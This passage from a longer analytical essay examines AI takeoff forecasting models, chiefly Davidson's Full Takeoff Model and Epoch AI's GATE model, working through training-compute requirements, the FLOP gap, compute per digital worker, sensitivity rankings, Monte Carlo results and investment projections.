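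The gain comes entirely from AI helping with research and production for longer, so it could disappear if whatever makes the last tasks hard also makes early AI less useful. A critic of the model tested this by widening the gap to seven orders of magnitude, making unautomated tasks hold research back more (a substitution parameter of −1.25), and ruling out any tradeoff between training compute and runtime compute. Full automation then came later than in the best-guess run, so a slower transition leads to an earlier finish only when nothing else changes.

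### Ten trillion workers

A training run of 10³⁶ FLOP that lasts four months needs chips delivering about 10²⁹ effective FLOP/s. Once the run ends, those chips can be used to run digital workers. At Davidson's 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per worker, they can run ten trillion, nearly 3,000 for every person employed today. The table shows the same calculation for workers that need 10, 100 and 10,000 times as much compute, and for training that takes less compute.

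| Compute per worker | Training takes 10³⁶ FLOP | 10³² FLOP | 10³⁰ FLOP | 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 10 trillion | 1 billion | 10 million | 100,000 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 1 trillion | 100 million | 1 million | 10,000 |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 100 billion | 10 million | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 1 billion | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

If training takes 10³⁶ FLOP and each digital worker needs 100 times the estimated compute, the training chips could still run almost 30 digital workers for each human one. If each needs 10,000 times the estimate, the same chips could run a billion. The *Takeoff speeds report* suggests that the largest training run might use at most 30% of the world's compute for four months. In that case, all the world's chips could run about three billion digital workers, close to the number of people in work. A shortage of compute to run digital workers would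 delay full automation only if each needed even more than that.

Even then the delay would be short. In the median of Davidson's simulations, software efficiency doubles every 0.2 years by the last year before full automation. At that rate, software gains would make up for a tenfold shortfall in compute in about eight months.

Research needs far fewer workers than the whole economy. The model starts with 1.6 million people in software research and 16 million in hardware research. The *Takeoff speeds report* acknowledges that both figures are at least ten times too high, but that this hardly matters because training is nearly always the bottleneck.

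The compute per worker in Davidson's model also involves some guesswork. The model starts from 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the most demanding tasks and assumes that an AI gets much more done than a person. In research the advantage is 60-fold, the product of three factors: ten for thinking faster, three for not needing sleep or leisure, and two for better motivation. In other work it is sixfold, because faster thinking helps less. Without any of these advantages, research would need 60 times as much compute per worker, which is well within the surplus.

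The model treats compute per worker and training compute as separate inputs. A user who changes only compute per worker may miss its main effect, which, as in Cotra's method, comes through training. By the rule of thumb in the *Takeoff speeds report*, ten times the running compute per worker goes with a hundred times the training compute, so the user has to raise both. At two years per factor of ten, the extra training compute would delay full automation by about four years.

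### Trading the surplus for a smaller training run

Ten trillion workers are more than anyone needs, so developers could use some of the spare compute to make up for weaker training. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which choosing the best of 100 solutions to a math problem helped as much as making the model 30 times larger.

In Davidson's example, a training run uses 10³⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the full requirement. The chips used for training could then run 100 billion AI workers at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s each. If the weaker AI needs a hundred times as much compute to do the same work, these workers would produce as much as a billion fully trained ones, which might be enough for full automation. Davidson estimates that using more compute to run the AI could reduce the training compute needed by one to three orders of magnitude, and that this brings full automation forward by about five years in his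 model's best-guess run.

The trade also makes compute per worker matter again, because it uses up the surplus that made errors harmless. The table extends the example by showing the smallest training run that still gives the output of a billion workers. The last column assumes that saving two orders of magnitude is worth the full five years, spread evenly.

| Compute per worker | Smallest sufficient training run | Delay compared with 10¹⁶ FLOP/s |
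|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 10³⁴ FLOP | none |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 1.3 years |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 10³⁵ FLOP | 2.5 years |
| 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10³⁶ FLOP | 5 years |

A tenfold error therefore causes a delay of about 15 months instead of none. The delay stops growing once the surplus is gone, since the developer can always fall back on the full training run. The trade's savings depend heavily on the exchange rate. Davidson also mentions a less favourable rate, a hundred times the runtime compute for a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the trade initially saves only 1.3 orders of magnitude, and a tenfold rise in compute per worker reduces the saving by a third of an order of magnitude instead of half.

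### When training is cheap

The surplus exists only because training takes so much compute. If training takes 10²⁸ FLOP, the same chips can run just 100,000 AI workers at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s each. Davidson notes that if training takes less than 10²⁸ FLOP, there may be too few AI workers to speed up research significantly.

The *Takeoff speeds report* puts the number of high-quality AI software researchers at about 20,000 and assumes that roughly a tenth of all compute goes to software research. After a 10²⁸ FLOP training run, that share would run 10,000 AI researchers, increasing the workforce by half. If each AI researcher needed ten times as much compute, there would be 1,000, an increase of 5%. If each needed a tenth as much, there would be 100,000, and the workforce would grow to six times its size. These figures leave out AI's advantages in speed and working hours. A tenfold error in compute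 per worker made no difference when training required more compute, but here it determines whether AI changes the pace of research at all. Hardware research employs more people, so a shortage of compute for running AIs can delay its automation when the training requirement is below about 10³¹ FLOP, though the report notes that this figure needs checking.

Training runs have probably already passed the equivalent of 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The largest in mid-2022 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Astral Codex Ten's figures imply that physical training compute grows about 3.6-fold a year and software efficiency threefold. At those rates, the largest runs of late 2026 would take around 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, equivalent to about 5 × 10²⁹ with 2020 algorithms. This extrapolation would have to be 50 times too high for the largest runs not to have passed 10²⁸. Since AI still cannot do every cognitive task,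 the training requirement is very likely above 10²⁸.

A training requirement of 10³⁰ or 10³¹ FLOP is still possible, and compute per worker would matter in that case. But the training chips alone would be a poor way to estimate the number of AI workers, because a four-month run of 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP uses only about half a percent of the computing power of the AI chips in Stanford HAI's count. Together, those chips could run about a billion AI workers at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s each, or one for every three or four employed people. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s each, they could run 100 million, which is plenty for research but far too few to replace the world's workforce.

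Those numbers also assume that software progress since 2020 has reduced the compute needed to run AI by the same factor as the compute needed to train it. If it has helped only with training, the same chips could run just 1.4 million workers at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. A forecast of full automation soon therefore depends on both how much compute a worker needed in 2020 and how much that requirement has fallen since.

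### Harder last tasks, easier first ones

The critic's main objection is that Davidson gives no argument for why, or under what conditions, the model should be a reliable guide to the real world. The critic also has a narrower, technical objection to how the model spreads tasks between easy and hard. A user sets the training requirement and the FLOP gap, and the model fills in the rest of the curve so that the distance from the first automated tasks to 20%, measured in orders of magnitude, is always half the distance from 20% to 100%.

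Suppose new evidence shows that the hardest tasks need compute-intensive trial-and-error training, so the requirement for 100% of tasks rises from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP. Nothing has changed for the easier tasks, so the requirement for 20% stays at 10³², and the gap between the two grows from four orders of magnitude to seven. The model then stretches the lower part of the curve as well. This lowers the requirement for 6% of tasks from 5 × 10³⁰ to 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, even though the new evidence was only about the hardest tasks, and the investor "wake-up" comes about two and a half years earlier.

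The evidence the user entered does not support that result. When the critic rewrote the code to keep the lower part of the curve fixed, the wake-up date stopped moving, and going from 20% to full automation took 11 years instead of 8.6.

One argument for the original curve is that if tasks are spread widely above 20%, they may well be spread widely below it too. The *Takeoff speeds report* also concedes that the lower part is probably too short. Davidson's best guess was that getting from 1% to 20% takes about as many orders of magnitude as getting from 20% to 100%. He used half that many because a longer lower part, combined with a low training requirement, would have implied that the AI of 2022 could already do much more than 1% of tasks.

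The technical objection changes the three published dates only modestly. In the 10³⁹ case, keeping the gap between 6% and 20% at its best-guess width of 1.3 orders of magnitude raises the wake-up requirement from 10³¹ to 5 × 10³¹ FLOP. At 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, reaching the higher requirement takes an extra 1.6 years. Even if full automation were delayed by the same amount, it would move only from 2050 to about 2052. The same correction brings the 10³³ case forward by less than a year. The spread between the earliest and latest dates grows from 12 years to a little over 14 at most.

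The shape of the curve matters more if the gap between automating 20% of tasks and automating all of them nearly closes. Suppose a new technique lets AI go from 20% to 100% with almost no extra compute, so that full automation needs only 10³² FLOP. The original curve then raises the compute requirements for early tasks towards 10³² as well. Investors wake up three years later than in the best-guess run, and full automation comes only a little over a year sooner. If the lower part of the curve is held in place, full automation comes 3.4 years sooner.

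The model uses the same curve for running compute, so a user who raises compute per worker only for the hardest tasks also lowers it for the easiest. This would make early automation look easier than the user intended if training takes little compute, but it hardly matters if training takes a lot, because there is then compute to spare at every stage.

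## Davidson's Full Takeoff Model: which parameters matter most

Davidson ranked the seven parameters that most affect the time from 20% to full automation, and neither compute per worker nor the returns to hardware research is among them. The training requirement comes first and the FLOP gap second. He got this ranking by varying one parameter at a time around his best guesses. Some parameters matter much more away from those guesses, and delays that the model leaves out can matter as much as any parameter on the list.

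### The seven parameters

Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, the program used for the test, ranks parameters by how much the length of the transition changes between each parameter's conservative and aggressive values. Davidson's summary gives this ranking but not the size of each effect. The table adds the closest available figure for each parameter, taken from other runs of the model or from its equations.

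| Rank | Parameter | A rough idea of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training requirement | If the median falls from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, the median transition is 1.2 years shorter and full automation comes almost ten years earlier |
| 2 | FLOP gap | Each extra order of magnitude lengthens the transition by about a year and a quarter |
| 3 | Penalty for parallel research (doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress) | No comparable figure |
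| 4 | Returns to software research | With 3.5 doublings of efficiency per doubling of cumulative spending, instead of 1.25, full automation comes about three years earlier |
| 5 | How much easier AI research is to automate than other work | Allowing for this shortens the median transition by about a year |
| 6 | How far tasks still left to people hold research back | With half the tasks automated, unlimited AI labour raises research output eightfold if the substitution parameter is −0.5, but 3.5-fold if it is −1.25 |
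| 7 | How far running compute can replace training compute | Allowing the trade brings full automation forward by about five years |

These figures measure different things, so they can't confirm the order, but they do show that a ranking by date would differ. The tradeoff between running and training compute moves the date by five years but ranks last here, probably because it brings the 20% point forward along with full automation. A wider FLOP gap lengthens the transition but makes full automation arrive sooner.

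Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which introduced the model's website, calls the test "a superficial sensitivity analysis". The description is fair for any test that starts from a single set of best guesses.

### Why compute per worker and hardware returns are missing

Compute per worker is not among the parameters that matter most because the model has so many digital workers. With Davidson's best guesses, training an AI that can do every cognitive task takes about 13 orders of magnitude more compute than running it for one human working year, so changing only compute per worker has little effect.

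Hardware returns are probably missing because their plausible range is narrow. Historical estimates run only from 4.3 to 6.7 doublings of price-performance for each doubling of cumulative research spending.

This range matters little in a simple calculation that uses the growth rates just after investors wake up to AI, leaves out AI's own help with research, and assumes developers cover one order of magnitude by giving the largest training run a bigger share of the world's chips. Crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude then takes 9.4 years with the lowest estimate of hardware returns and 8.2 years with the highest. Widening the gap from two orders of magnitude to six increases the time from three years to almost 15.

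The pace of hardware progress still varies widely within a run. In the median of Davidson's simulations, price-performance doubles every 3.1 years a decade before full automation, every 2.7 years five years before, and every 0.3 years one year before. A fixed doubling time of 2.5 years, which Cotra assumed, is roughly right until the last few years before full automation, but it misses nearly all of the acceleration in those years.

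### Ten thousand runs

The Monte Carlo analysis varies all the parameters at once. Each draw falls between a parameter's conservative and aggressive values, with the best guess as the median. In its notes to the code, Epoch AI describes these values as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. If so, the sampling leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of each parameter's distribution.

The training requirement has its own distribution, which Davidson took from Cotra. He raised the requirement tenfold because full automation is a higher bar than her transformative AI. He also cut from 10% to 4% the chance that training needs more compute than all of evolution.

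Davidson assumed strong or moderate correlations between some parameters. If spending grows quickly in one area of AI, it usually grows quickly in the others. Low training requirements tend to go with narrow FLOP gaps, and also with faster growth in investment, because spending starts from a lower base. Davidson thinks he probably made the correlations too strong, which would make extreme results too common. The limits on each parameter's range have the opposite effect.

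When Davidson redrew combinations that contradicted the limits of existing AI, he kept the training requirement fixed because Cotra had already adjusted her distribution for those limits. The FLOP gap therefore had to narrow. His rule was that AI could not yet readily automate more than 1% of the economy. With the task curve in the model's code and a largest training run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, this rule limits the gap to about 7.8 orders of magnitude if training takes 10³⁶ FLOP, 4.4 if it takes 10³¹ FLOP, and 2.4 if it takes 10²⁸ FLOP.

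Davidson repeated the analysis with a distribution centred on 10³¹ FLOP, for readers who thought his requirement was too high. The table compares the two analyses.

| Result | Median training requirement (FLOP) | 10th percentile | 50th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of full automation | 10³⁶ | 2029.6 | 2043.3 | 2100 or later |
| Date of full automation | 10³¹ | 2027.0 | 2033.7 | 2054.9 |
| Years from 20% to 100% automation | 10³⁶ | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
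| Years from 20% to 100% automation | 10³¹ | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| Years from 5% to 20% growth of gross world product | 10³⁶ | 0.7 | 2.4 | 12.2 |

The median transition takes 2.9 years, compared with five years in the best-guess run. About one year of the difference comes from redrawing the impossible combinations, which narrows the median gap. The other year comes from runs in which AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

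The transition times cover only runs that reach full automation by 2100, about 89% of the total in the main analysis. The excluded runs probably include many slow transitions, so the true spread is wider than the table shows.

### What a factor of ten is worth

The median date moves by 9.6 years over five orders of magnitude, or 1.9 years per factor of ten, which is close to the two years in Davidson's three separate scenarios. The median transition shortens by only about three months per factor of ten.

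The training requirement affects late dates for full automation much more than early ones, a difference the median doesn't show. Each factor of ten in the requirement shifts the 10th-percentile date by half a year, the 80th by 5.2 years, and the 90th by at least nine. A better estimate of the requirement is therefore of little use to someone who already expects full automation soon, but very useful to someone planning for it to arrive late.

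The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training requirement, because the FLOP gap changes with it. If each order of magnitude in the gap adds a year and a quarter to the transition, a median gap one order of magnitude narrower would explain the whole fall from 2.9 years to 1.7. Davidson also argues that a low training requirement shortens the transition because the largest training run then uses only a small share of the world's chips at the start, so developers can cross much of the gap just by using more chips.

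A tenfold change in the FLOP gap seems to affect the length of the transition more than a tenfold change in the training requirement. The training requirement probably ranks first because its plausible range is much wider and because very high requirements produce very slow transitions. If better evidence narrowed that range, the FLOP gap could rank first without any change to the model.

### Testing the order at other settings

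*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an expert review of Davidson's report, objects that testing parameters around their default values is misleading if one parameter's effect depends on the values of the others. The reviewer asks for each parameter's average effect across all possible values of the other parameters, and for the joint effect of each pair.

Compute per worker, for example, has almost no effect when training takes 10³⁶ FLOP. But about half the runs in the second Monte Carlo analysis have a training requirement below 10³¹ FLOP, where a shortage of compute for running AIs can start to delay the automation of hardware research. A ranking of the most important parameters at those settings might include compute per worker.

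The effect of hardware, software and spending growth also depends on the training requirement. In 2025 an analyst updated the model, which at the time projected full automation in 2040 under its default settings. The analyst raised the growth of effective training compute from 2.5-fold a year to the measured rate of about 12-fold. The analyst also lowered the training requirement to 2 × 10³² FLOP, based on a guess that the AI of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. The table shows the projected date of full automation for each combination of settings.

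| Training requirement | Original growth rates | Faster growth rates |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 2040 | Late 2034 |
| 2 × 10³² FLOP | 2032 | Late 2028 |

Raising the training requirement tenfold delays the projected date by 2.2 years at the original growth rates and by 1.6 years at the faster ones. The faster rates bring the date forward by more than five years if the training requirement is high, and by three or four if it is low. The training requirement has the larger effect in both cases, but it is based on a guess about how much research AI could already do, while the growth rates are based on measurements.

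Compute per worker also starts to matter at the lower requirement, because the training chips could then run only about two billion digital workers, fewer than the number of employed people.

### Objections from the expert review

The review's main criticism concerns the FLOP gap, the second-ranked parameter, which is supposed to measure the distance between tasks that are easy for AI and tasks that are hard for it. Some of Davidson's evidence instead measures the range of human ability within one activity, such as Go. AI has passed the whole human range in some activities while barely starting on others, so the range within one activity is weak evidence of the distance between activities.

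The reviewer thinks comparisons of brain size and intelligence are more relevant, but they give only a minimum for the gap. Davidson combined several such minimums as if they were estimates, when the largest should count most. Language tasks alone seem to differ by at least four orders of magnitude, and tasks that AI has to learn by trial and error may add another four. If each extra order of magnitude lengthened the transition equally, a gap of eight orders of magnitude would double the best-guess transition to about ten years.

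Another objection is to the equation that multiplies hardware by software, which implies that a better algorithm gives the same advantage in a small training run as in a huge one. The review cites a comparison in which the advantage of transformers, the networks behind today's language models, over an older type called LSTMs grew with the amount of compute. If that pattern continued from 10²⁴ FLOP to 10³⁶, the advantage would grow about 150-fold, and three such improvements would multiply efficiency by several million.

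At 1.9 years per factor of ten, one such improvement would bring the median date forward by about four years, and three by about 12. Extrapolating a comparison of two network types across 12 orders of magnitude is speculative, but varying the existing parameters cannot reveal an effect that the equation rules out.

The reviewer also wanted the model to let developers trade running compute for training compute, an option that was switched off in the version under review but is included in the published Monte Carlo results. The reviewer also asked for validation, for example by starting the model in 2012 and checking its forecast of the next ten years. The later finding that effective compute was growing 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold suggests this check would have been worthwhile.

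The reviewer expected a faster and earlier transition than the model predicts, because a new algorithmic trick might complete it within a few years. But if progress follows something like the model, the reviewer expected a slower transition because of the wider gap. Kannegieter, who reviewed the report separately, gave five arguments for later median dates.

### Delays outside the model

The model ignores the time organisations take to adopt AI. Davidson accepts that the simulated economic growth rates are therefore probably too high, which makes the time from 5% to 20% growth the least reliable result in the Monte Carlo table.

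Davidson expects shorter delays in AI research and chip production, where companies face fewer regulations and no wary customers. He also partly accounts for delays by assuming a narrower FLOP gap. The review accepts that delays and a narrower gap can both shorten the measured transition, but argues that they produce different kinds of growth. Near full automation, software progress in the model can accelerate without limit, but not if every improvement takes a fixed time to put into use, even a few months.

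Davidson's personal forecast roughly corrects for what the model omits. He made transitions about 30% longer to account for slow deployment and the time people need to change jobs. He also added about ten percentage points to the chance of a transition lasting less than a year, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump. The median stays at about three years, but the 10th percentile falls from 0.8 years to 0.3 and the 90th rises from 12.5 to 20.

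Delays can change a forecast even more when the question is about a particular year. In May 2023 another forecaster, who also treated compute as the main driver of AI progress, published a probability distribution for when transformative AI would arrive. One input was an estimate of the compute needed to train a language model whose long texts are nearly indistinguishable from human writing, with an upper limit of about 10³⁵ FLOP for texts longer than an average scientific paper. The forecaster's central guess for transformative AI was lower, at 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, give or take three orders of magnitude.

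The forecast gave a 2% chance of transformative AI before 2030. A commenter pointed out that Davidson's simulations with a median of 10³¹ FLOP gave about a 28% chance of full automation by then.

The training requirements explain only part of the difference. With both converted to the same year's algorithms, the forecaster's requirement was roughly 20 times higher. Based on the shifts per factor of ten found above for the 20th percentile and the median, that would lower the 28% to between 13% and 22%.

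Most of the remaining difference came from events the simulations exclude. The forecaster allowed for regulation, war and a coordinated slowdown, and added about four years because robots were still unimpressive. Deployment would take another one to three years. The definition of transformative AI also required a visible effect, such as world output 30% above its previous peak, whereas Davidson counts what AI could readily do.

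The commenter replied that there was at least a 20% chance of no serious delay. A fifth of 28% is between 5% and 6%, so delays alone could not justify 2%. The commenter also argued that uncertainty about the model should raise such a low figure. The forecaster changed the estimate to 5% and later to 18%, explaining that the original number came partly from the tool used to draw the distribution.

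In the same exchange, the forecaster calculated that the AI chips of 2023 could run at most about ten million AI workers if each needed the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Because the human workforce is around three billion, the forecaster concluded that explosive growth within four years was very unlikely. The commenter answered that AI companies could put those workers into AI research, a field of no more than about 300,000 people. If each worker needed ten times as much compute, the chips could still run a million, enough to transform AI research but negligible next to the world's workforce.

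## Epoch AI's GATE model: growth when investors respond to the value of automation

In Davidson's model, investment in AI speeds up by preset amounts once AI can do 6% of tasks. In *GATE* (short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), investment depends on what automation will be worth, so people can invest heavily years before AI earns much. Compute per worker and hardware prices then affect growth partly by changing how much people invest. With the default settings, the best plan was to spend $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a hundred times the yearly rate of global spending on AI chips by the end of that year.

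### What the planner decides

An imaginary planner runs the world economy. Each year the planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research, and divides the available compute between training AI and running it. The goal is to make a typical household's consumption over time as valuable as possible, counting next year's consumption about 5% less than this year's. Output follows the equation

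Y = A × L^0.65 × K^0.35

K is capital, and L combines the labour of people and digital workers across all tasks. General technology (A) stays constant, so AI raises output only by adding labour. Research improves only chips and AI software.

In GATE, the planner pays for research out of economic output, and digital workers do none of it directly. A rise in compute per worker therefore slows research only by lowering that output. In Davidson's model, by contrast, AI itself takes over research tasks.

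### How research spending improves chips

Hardware efficiency (H) is *GATE*'s name for price-performance, in FLOP a year per dollar. With the paper's default settings, it grows at the rate

growth of H = θ × (research spending)^0.14 × H^(−0.077) × room left

θ is a constant that sets the initial growth rate to 27.5% a year. The negative exponent makes each improvement harder than the last. "Room left" starts at one and falls to zero as chips approach a physical limit. It is the number of orders of magnitude still to go, divided by the number at the start.

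At a continuous 27.5% a year, hardware efficiency doubles every 0.693 ÷ 0.275 = 2.5 years. Epoch AI considers anything from two to three years plausible. (The program works in one-year steps, and if it simply adds 27.5% each year, a doubling takes 2.9 years.)

That pace lasts only if research spending rises. At constant spending, chips take about 10 years to become ten times better, instead of 8.4, and by then growth has slowed to 18% a year. Keeping growth at 27.5% at that point would take 17 times the original research budget. Raising the budget tenfold at the start would shorten the doubling time only from 2.5 years to 1.8.

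The published figures for returns to hardware research are inconsistent. Epoch AI's current documentation gives Davidson's figure of 5.2 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research spending in the long run. The exponents in the paper imply 0.14 ÷ 0.077, or 1.8 doublings. The paper scales down the first exponent because extra research money partly raises researchers' pay, but it doesn't scale down the second. The difference has little effect at first. With returns of 5.2 instead of 1.8, growth after a tenfold improvement would be 21% instead of 18%.

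The physical limit has a similar problem, because Epoch AI calculated it for chips using 4-bit numbers, while the starting efficiency uses the H100's speed with 16-bit numbers. Using 16 bits for both would lower the limit from 10²³ to about 10²² FLOP a year per dollar, which is still within the range users can choose.

### Compute per worker, task by task

Most of the other models use one compute requirement for every AI worker, or a few. *GATE* gives each task its own:

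digital workers on a task = running compute for the task ÷ compute per worker

compute per worker = 10^(15 + 9i) × (training shortfall)²

Here i is the task's difficulty, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. The training shortfall is the training compute the task requires divided by the size of the largest training run so far. If that run is large enough, the shortfall is one and has no effect.

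The result is in FLOP per year. Dividing it by about 30 million, the number of seconds in a year, converts it to the FLOP/s used in other models. The easiest task needs 3 × 10⁷ FLOP/s, roughly what an early program needed to recognise 20 printed characters a second. The hardest needs 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 30 times Carlsmith's best guess for the brain. A task halfway up the scale needs 10¹² FLOP/s.

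Because of the squared term, making up for a training run that is ten times too small takes a hundred times more running compute per worker. The default settings allow running compute to rise by up to 100,000 times, which makes up for a training run about 300 times too small. The table shows how this changes the hardest task AI can perform at each stage.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Full training run (FLOP) | Compute per worker (FLOP/s) | Smallest usable training run (FLOP) | Compute per worker with that run (FLOP/s) |
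|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8 × 10³¹ | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 50% | 2 × 10³³ | 10¹² | 5 × 10³⁰ | 10¹⁷ |
| 70% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 6 × 10¹³ | 10³² | 6 × 10¹⁸ |
| 100% | 3 × 10³⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 10³⁴ | 3 × 10²¹ |

*GATE* counts a task as automated once AI can do it, even at the cost in the last column. At 3 × 10²¹ FLOP/s per worker, a person would be far cheaper. The share of tasks automated in *GATE* can therefore be much larger than the share anyone would pay AI to do.

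### Default settings

The next table lists the paper's main defaults and the ranges it allows.

| Setting | Default | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Initial hardware efficiency (FLOP a year per dollar) | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ |
| Maximum hardware efficiency (FLOP a year per dollar) | 10²³ | 10²¹ to 10²⁵ |
| Exponent on hardware research spending | 0.14 | 0.0625 to 1 |
| Exponent for improvements getting harder | 0.077 | 0.01 to 1 |
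| Training requirement (FLOP, 2025 algorithms) | 10³⁶·⁵ | 10³³ to 10⁴¹ |
| FLOP gap, as a fraction of the distance from the largest training run in 2025 to the training requirement | 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Compute per worker, easiest task (FLOP a year) | 10¹⁵ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Rise in compute per worker from easiest to hardest task (orders of magnitude) | 9 | 7 to 11 |
| Substitution parameter | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 |

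*GATE* uses Davidson's idea of a FLOP gap but sets it as a fraction of the distance, in orders of magnitude, between the largest training run at the start and the requirement. That run is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 10.8 orders of magnitude below the requirement, and the default gap is 5.9 orders of magnitude. AI can do 10% of tasks at the start, and each tenfold increase in effective training compute adds another 15% of all tasks.

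Raising the training requirement therefore also widens the gap, unless the user lowers the fraction. With a requirement of 10⁴¹ FLOP and the default fraction, the gap is 8.4 orders of magnitude.

### A tenfold change in compute per worker

Epoch AI has not published a run that varies compute per worker, so the effects below are inferred from the model's equations. These inferences use the default settings, hold capital constant, and assume that the world uses as much compute to run AI in a year as the largest training run has used in total.

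If AI is fully trained for every task it does, a tenfold rise in the compute needed to run each digital worker has little effect on output until nearly all tasks are automated. With 70% of tasks automated, the rise lowers output by less than 1%, because digital workers are so plentiful that output is limited by the tasks left to people. Once AI does every task, the same rise lowers output by 78%.

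The effect appears much earlier if developers use extra compute when running the AI to get more out of the smallest usable training run. The planner then leaves some tasks that AI could do to people, because using AI for them would cost too much.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Share worth giving to AI | Share worth giving to AI at ten times the compute per worker | Loss of output |
|---|---|---|---|
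| 30% | 23% | 18% | 8% |
| 60% | 48% | 44% | 12% |
| 100% | 82% | 78% | 26% |

The losses are modest because the planner can compensate with a relatively small increase in training compute. For a task with a training shortfall, compute per worker is inversely proportional to the square of the training run's size, so a run 3.2 times larger makes up for a tenfold error. Effective training compute has recently grown 10.7-fold a year, and at that rate the increase takes about six months. Once training is complete, only more running compute can make up for the error, and the world needs ten times as much.

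If each digital worker needs more compute, a dollar spent on chips buys fewer workers, but their scarcity makes each one worth more, which partly offsets the weaker incentive to invest. After full automation, chips earn 65% of output however much compute a worker needs, so spending on them should fall roughly in line with output. A tenfold rise in the compute requirement would then cut chip spending by about 78%. The number of chips added would fall much less, because in *GATE* chips are cheaper when the planner buys them more slowly. The planner would also have a stronger reason to put compute into training early on, since training lowers the cost of running AI.

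The pace of hardware progress has a similarly limited effect over the decade or so that automation takes. Chip efficiency improves 32-fold in ten years if it doubles every two years, and tenfold if it doubles every three. That difference amounts to half an order of magnitude of training compute, which corresponds to about 8% of tasks. By comparison, the range for the training requirement spans eight orders of magnitude.

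Epoch AI's list of the settings that matter most includes the training requirement, the FLOP gap, and the returns to hardware and software research, but not compute per worker. Epoch AI based the list on experience with the model and has said it plans to release a formal sensitivity analysis.

### Fast growth with most tasks still left to people

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report the results that surprised them most. With GATE's default settings, gross world product can grow by more than 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Explosive growth requires automating 50% to 70% of tasks.

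The production equation shows how a little automation can raise output so much. If digital workers are unlimited on the automated tasks, capital is constant, and people move to the remaining tasks, going from 10% of tasks automated to 30% raises output by 51%. If that takes two years, output grows 23% a year. Growth therefore depends as much on the speed of automation as on the share of tasks automated.

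Automation can move that fast in *GATE* because the planner controls all the world's AI compute. The default supply is 10²⁸ FLOP a year, 200 times the largest training run at the start. With the maximum use of compute for running AI, AI can go beyond the first 10% of tasks once a training run reaches about 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The planner could almost reach that size in the first year by putting every chip into one run. No real company can do that, because its rivals own most of the chips.

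Potlogea and Ho also tried substitution parameters further below zero, and growth still usually accelerated sharply. The next table suggests why by applying the bottleneck formula from Erdil and Besiroglu's model to *GATE*'s production equation, again with unlimited digital workers and constant capital. Each entry is output divided by its level when 10% of tasks are automated.

| Substitution parameter | 30% automated, people change tasks | 30% automated, people cannot | 90% automated, people change tasks | 90% automated, people cannot |
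|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.65 (default) | 1.5 | 1.3 | 37 | 9 |
| −2 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 8.5 | 2 |
| −5 | 1.2 | 1.03 | 5.6 | 1.3 |

If workers can change tasks, automation produces a large gain even in the harshest setting, because everyone AI replaces moves to the bottleneck tasks. If they can't, a strongly negative substitution parameter removes most of the gain until the last few tasks are automated.

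*GATE* has three optional frictions, and Potlogea and Ho switched them all on together:

- Developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, so the planner acts as if research spending were a tenth as effective.
- Investors think there is a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks, and learn the truth only when AI gets past that point.
- People whose tasks AI takes over never move to other tasks.

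Growth was still 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated, about the rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies in the 20th century, and it became explosive around full automation. But the published settings for this test list only the three frictions, so the substitution parameter presumably stayed at −0.65. By the equation above, fast growth would have been much harder to achieve if the test had combined immobile workers with a value of −2 or below. The test is therefore weaker evidence that growth survives bottlenecks than it first appears.

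### $25 trillion in 2025

The planner invests so much because full automation would be so valuable. Potlogea and Ho estimate that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do every task would capture much of that. Bringing full automation forward by even a year could justify spending trillions of dollars.

Accounts differ on how much the default plan initially invests in AI. When Epoch AI launched *GATE* in March 2025, it reported that the plan immediately put 20% of world output into AI, nearly $20 trillion a year, and called this unrealistic. Three months later, Potlogea and Ho reported $25 trillion, or 24% of output. In a later summary, Epoch AI gave the share as more than a fifth.

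Actual spending on chips was $240 billion a year in late 2025. Even if buildings, power and research brought the total to three times that, the planner's $25 trillion would still be about 35 times as much.

The frictions explain only part of the gap. Lowering the return to research barely changed the planner's first-year investment. Adding uncertainty about automation cut it from 24% of output to around 15%, which is still about $16 trillion. Potlogea and Ho suggest that investors may also fear regulation or special taxes, doubt that robots will become cheap enough for physical work, or follow convention. They say they can't identify the main cause, and they treat the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

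I think the planner's advantages explain the gap more than investors' behavior does. Under the model's default settings, the planner knows that full automation is possible and how much compute it needs. It can also collect a fifth of world output and keep all the gains. A company has to borrow the money, may misjudge the training requirement, and could lose the profits to a rival.

*GATE* also makes it very expensive to expand computing quickly. With the default settings, the cost of new chips is

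list price × ((1 + 2x)⁴ − 1) ÷ 8x

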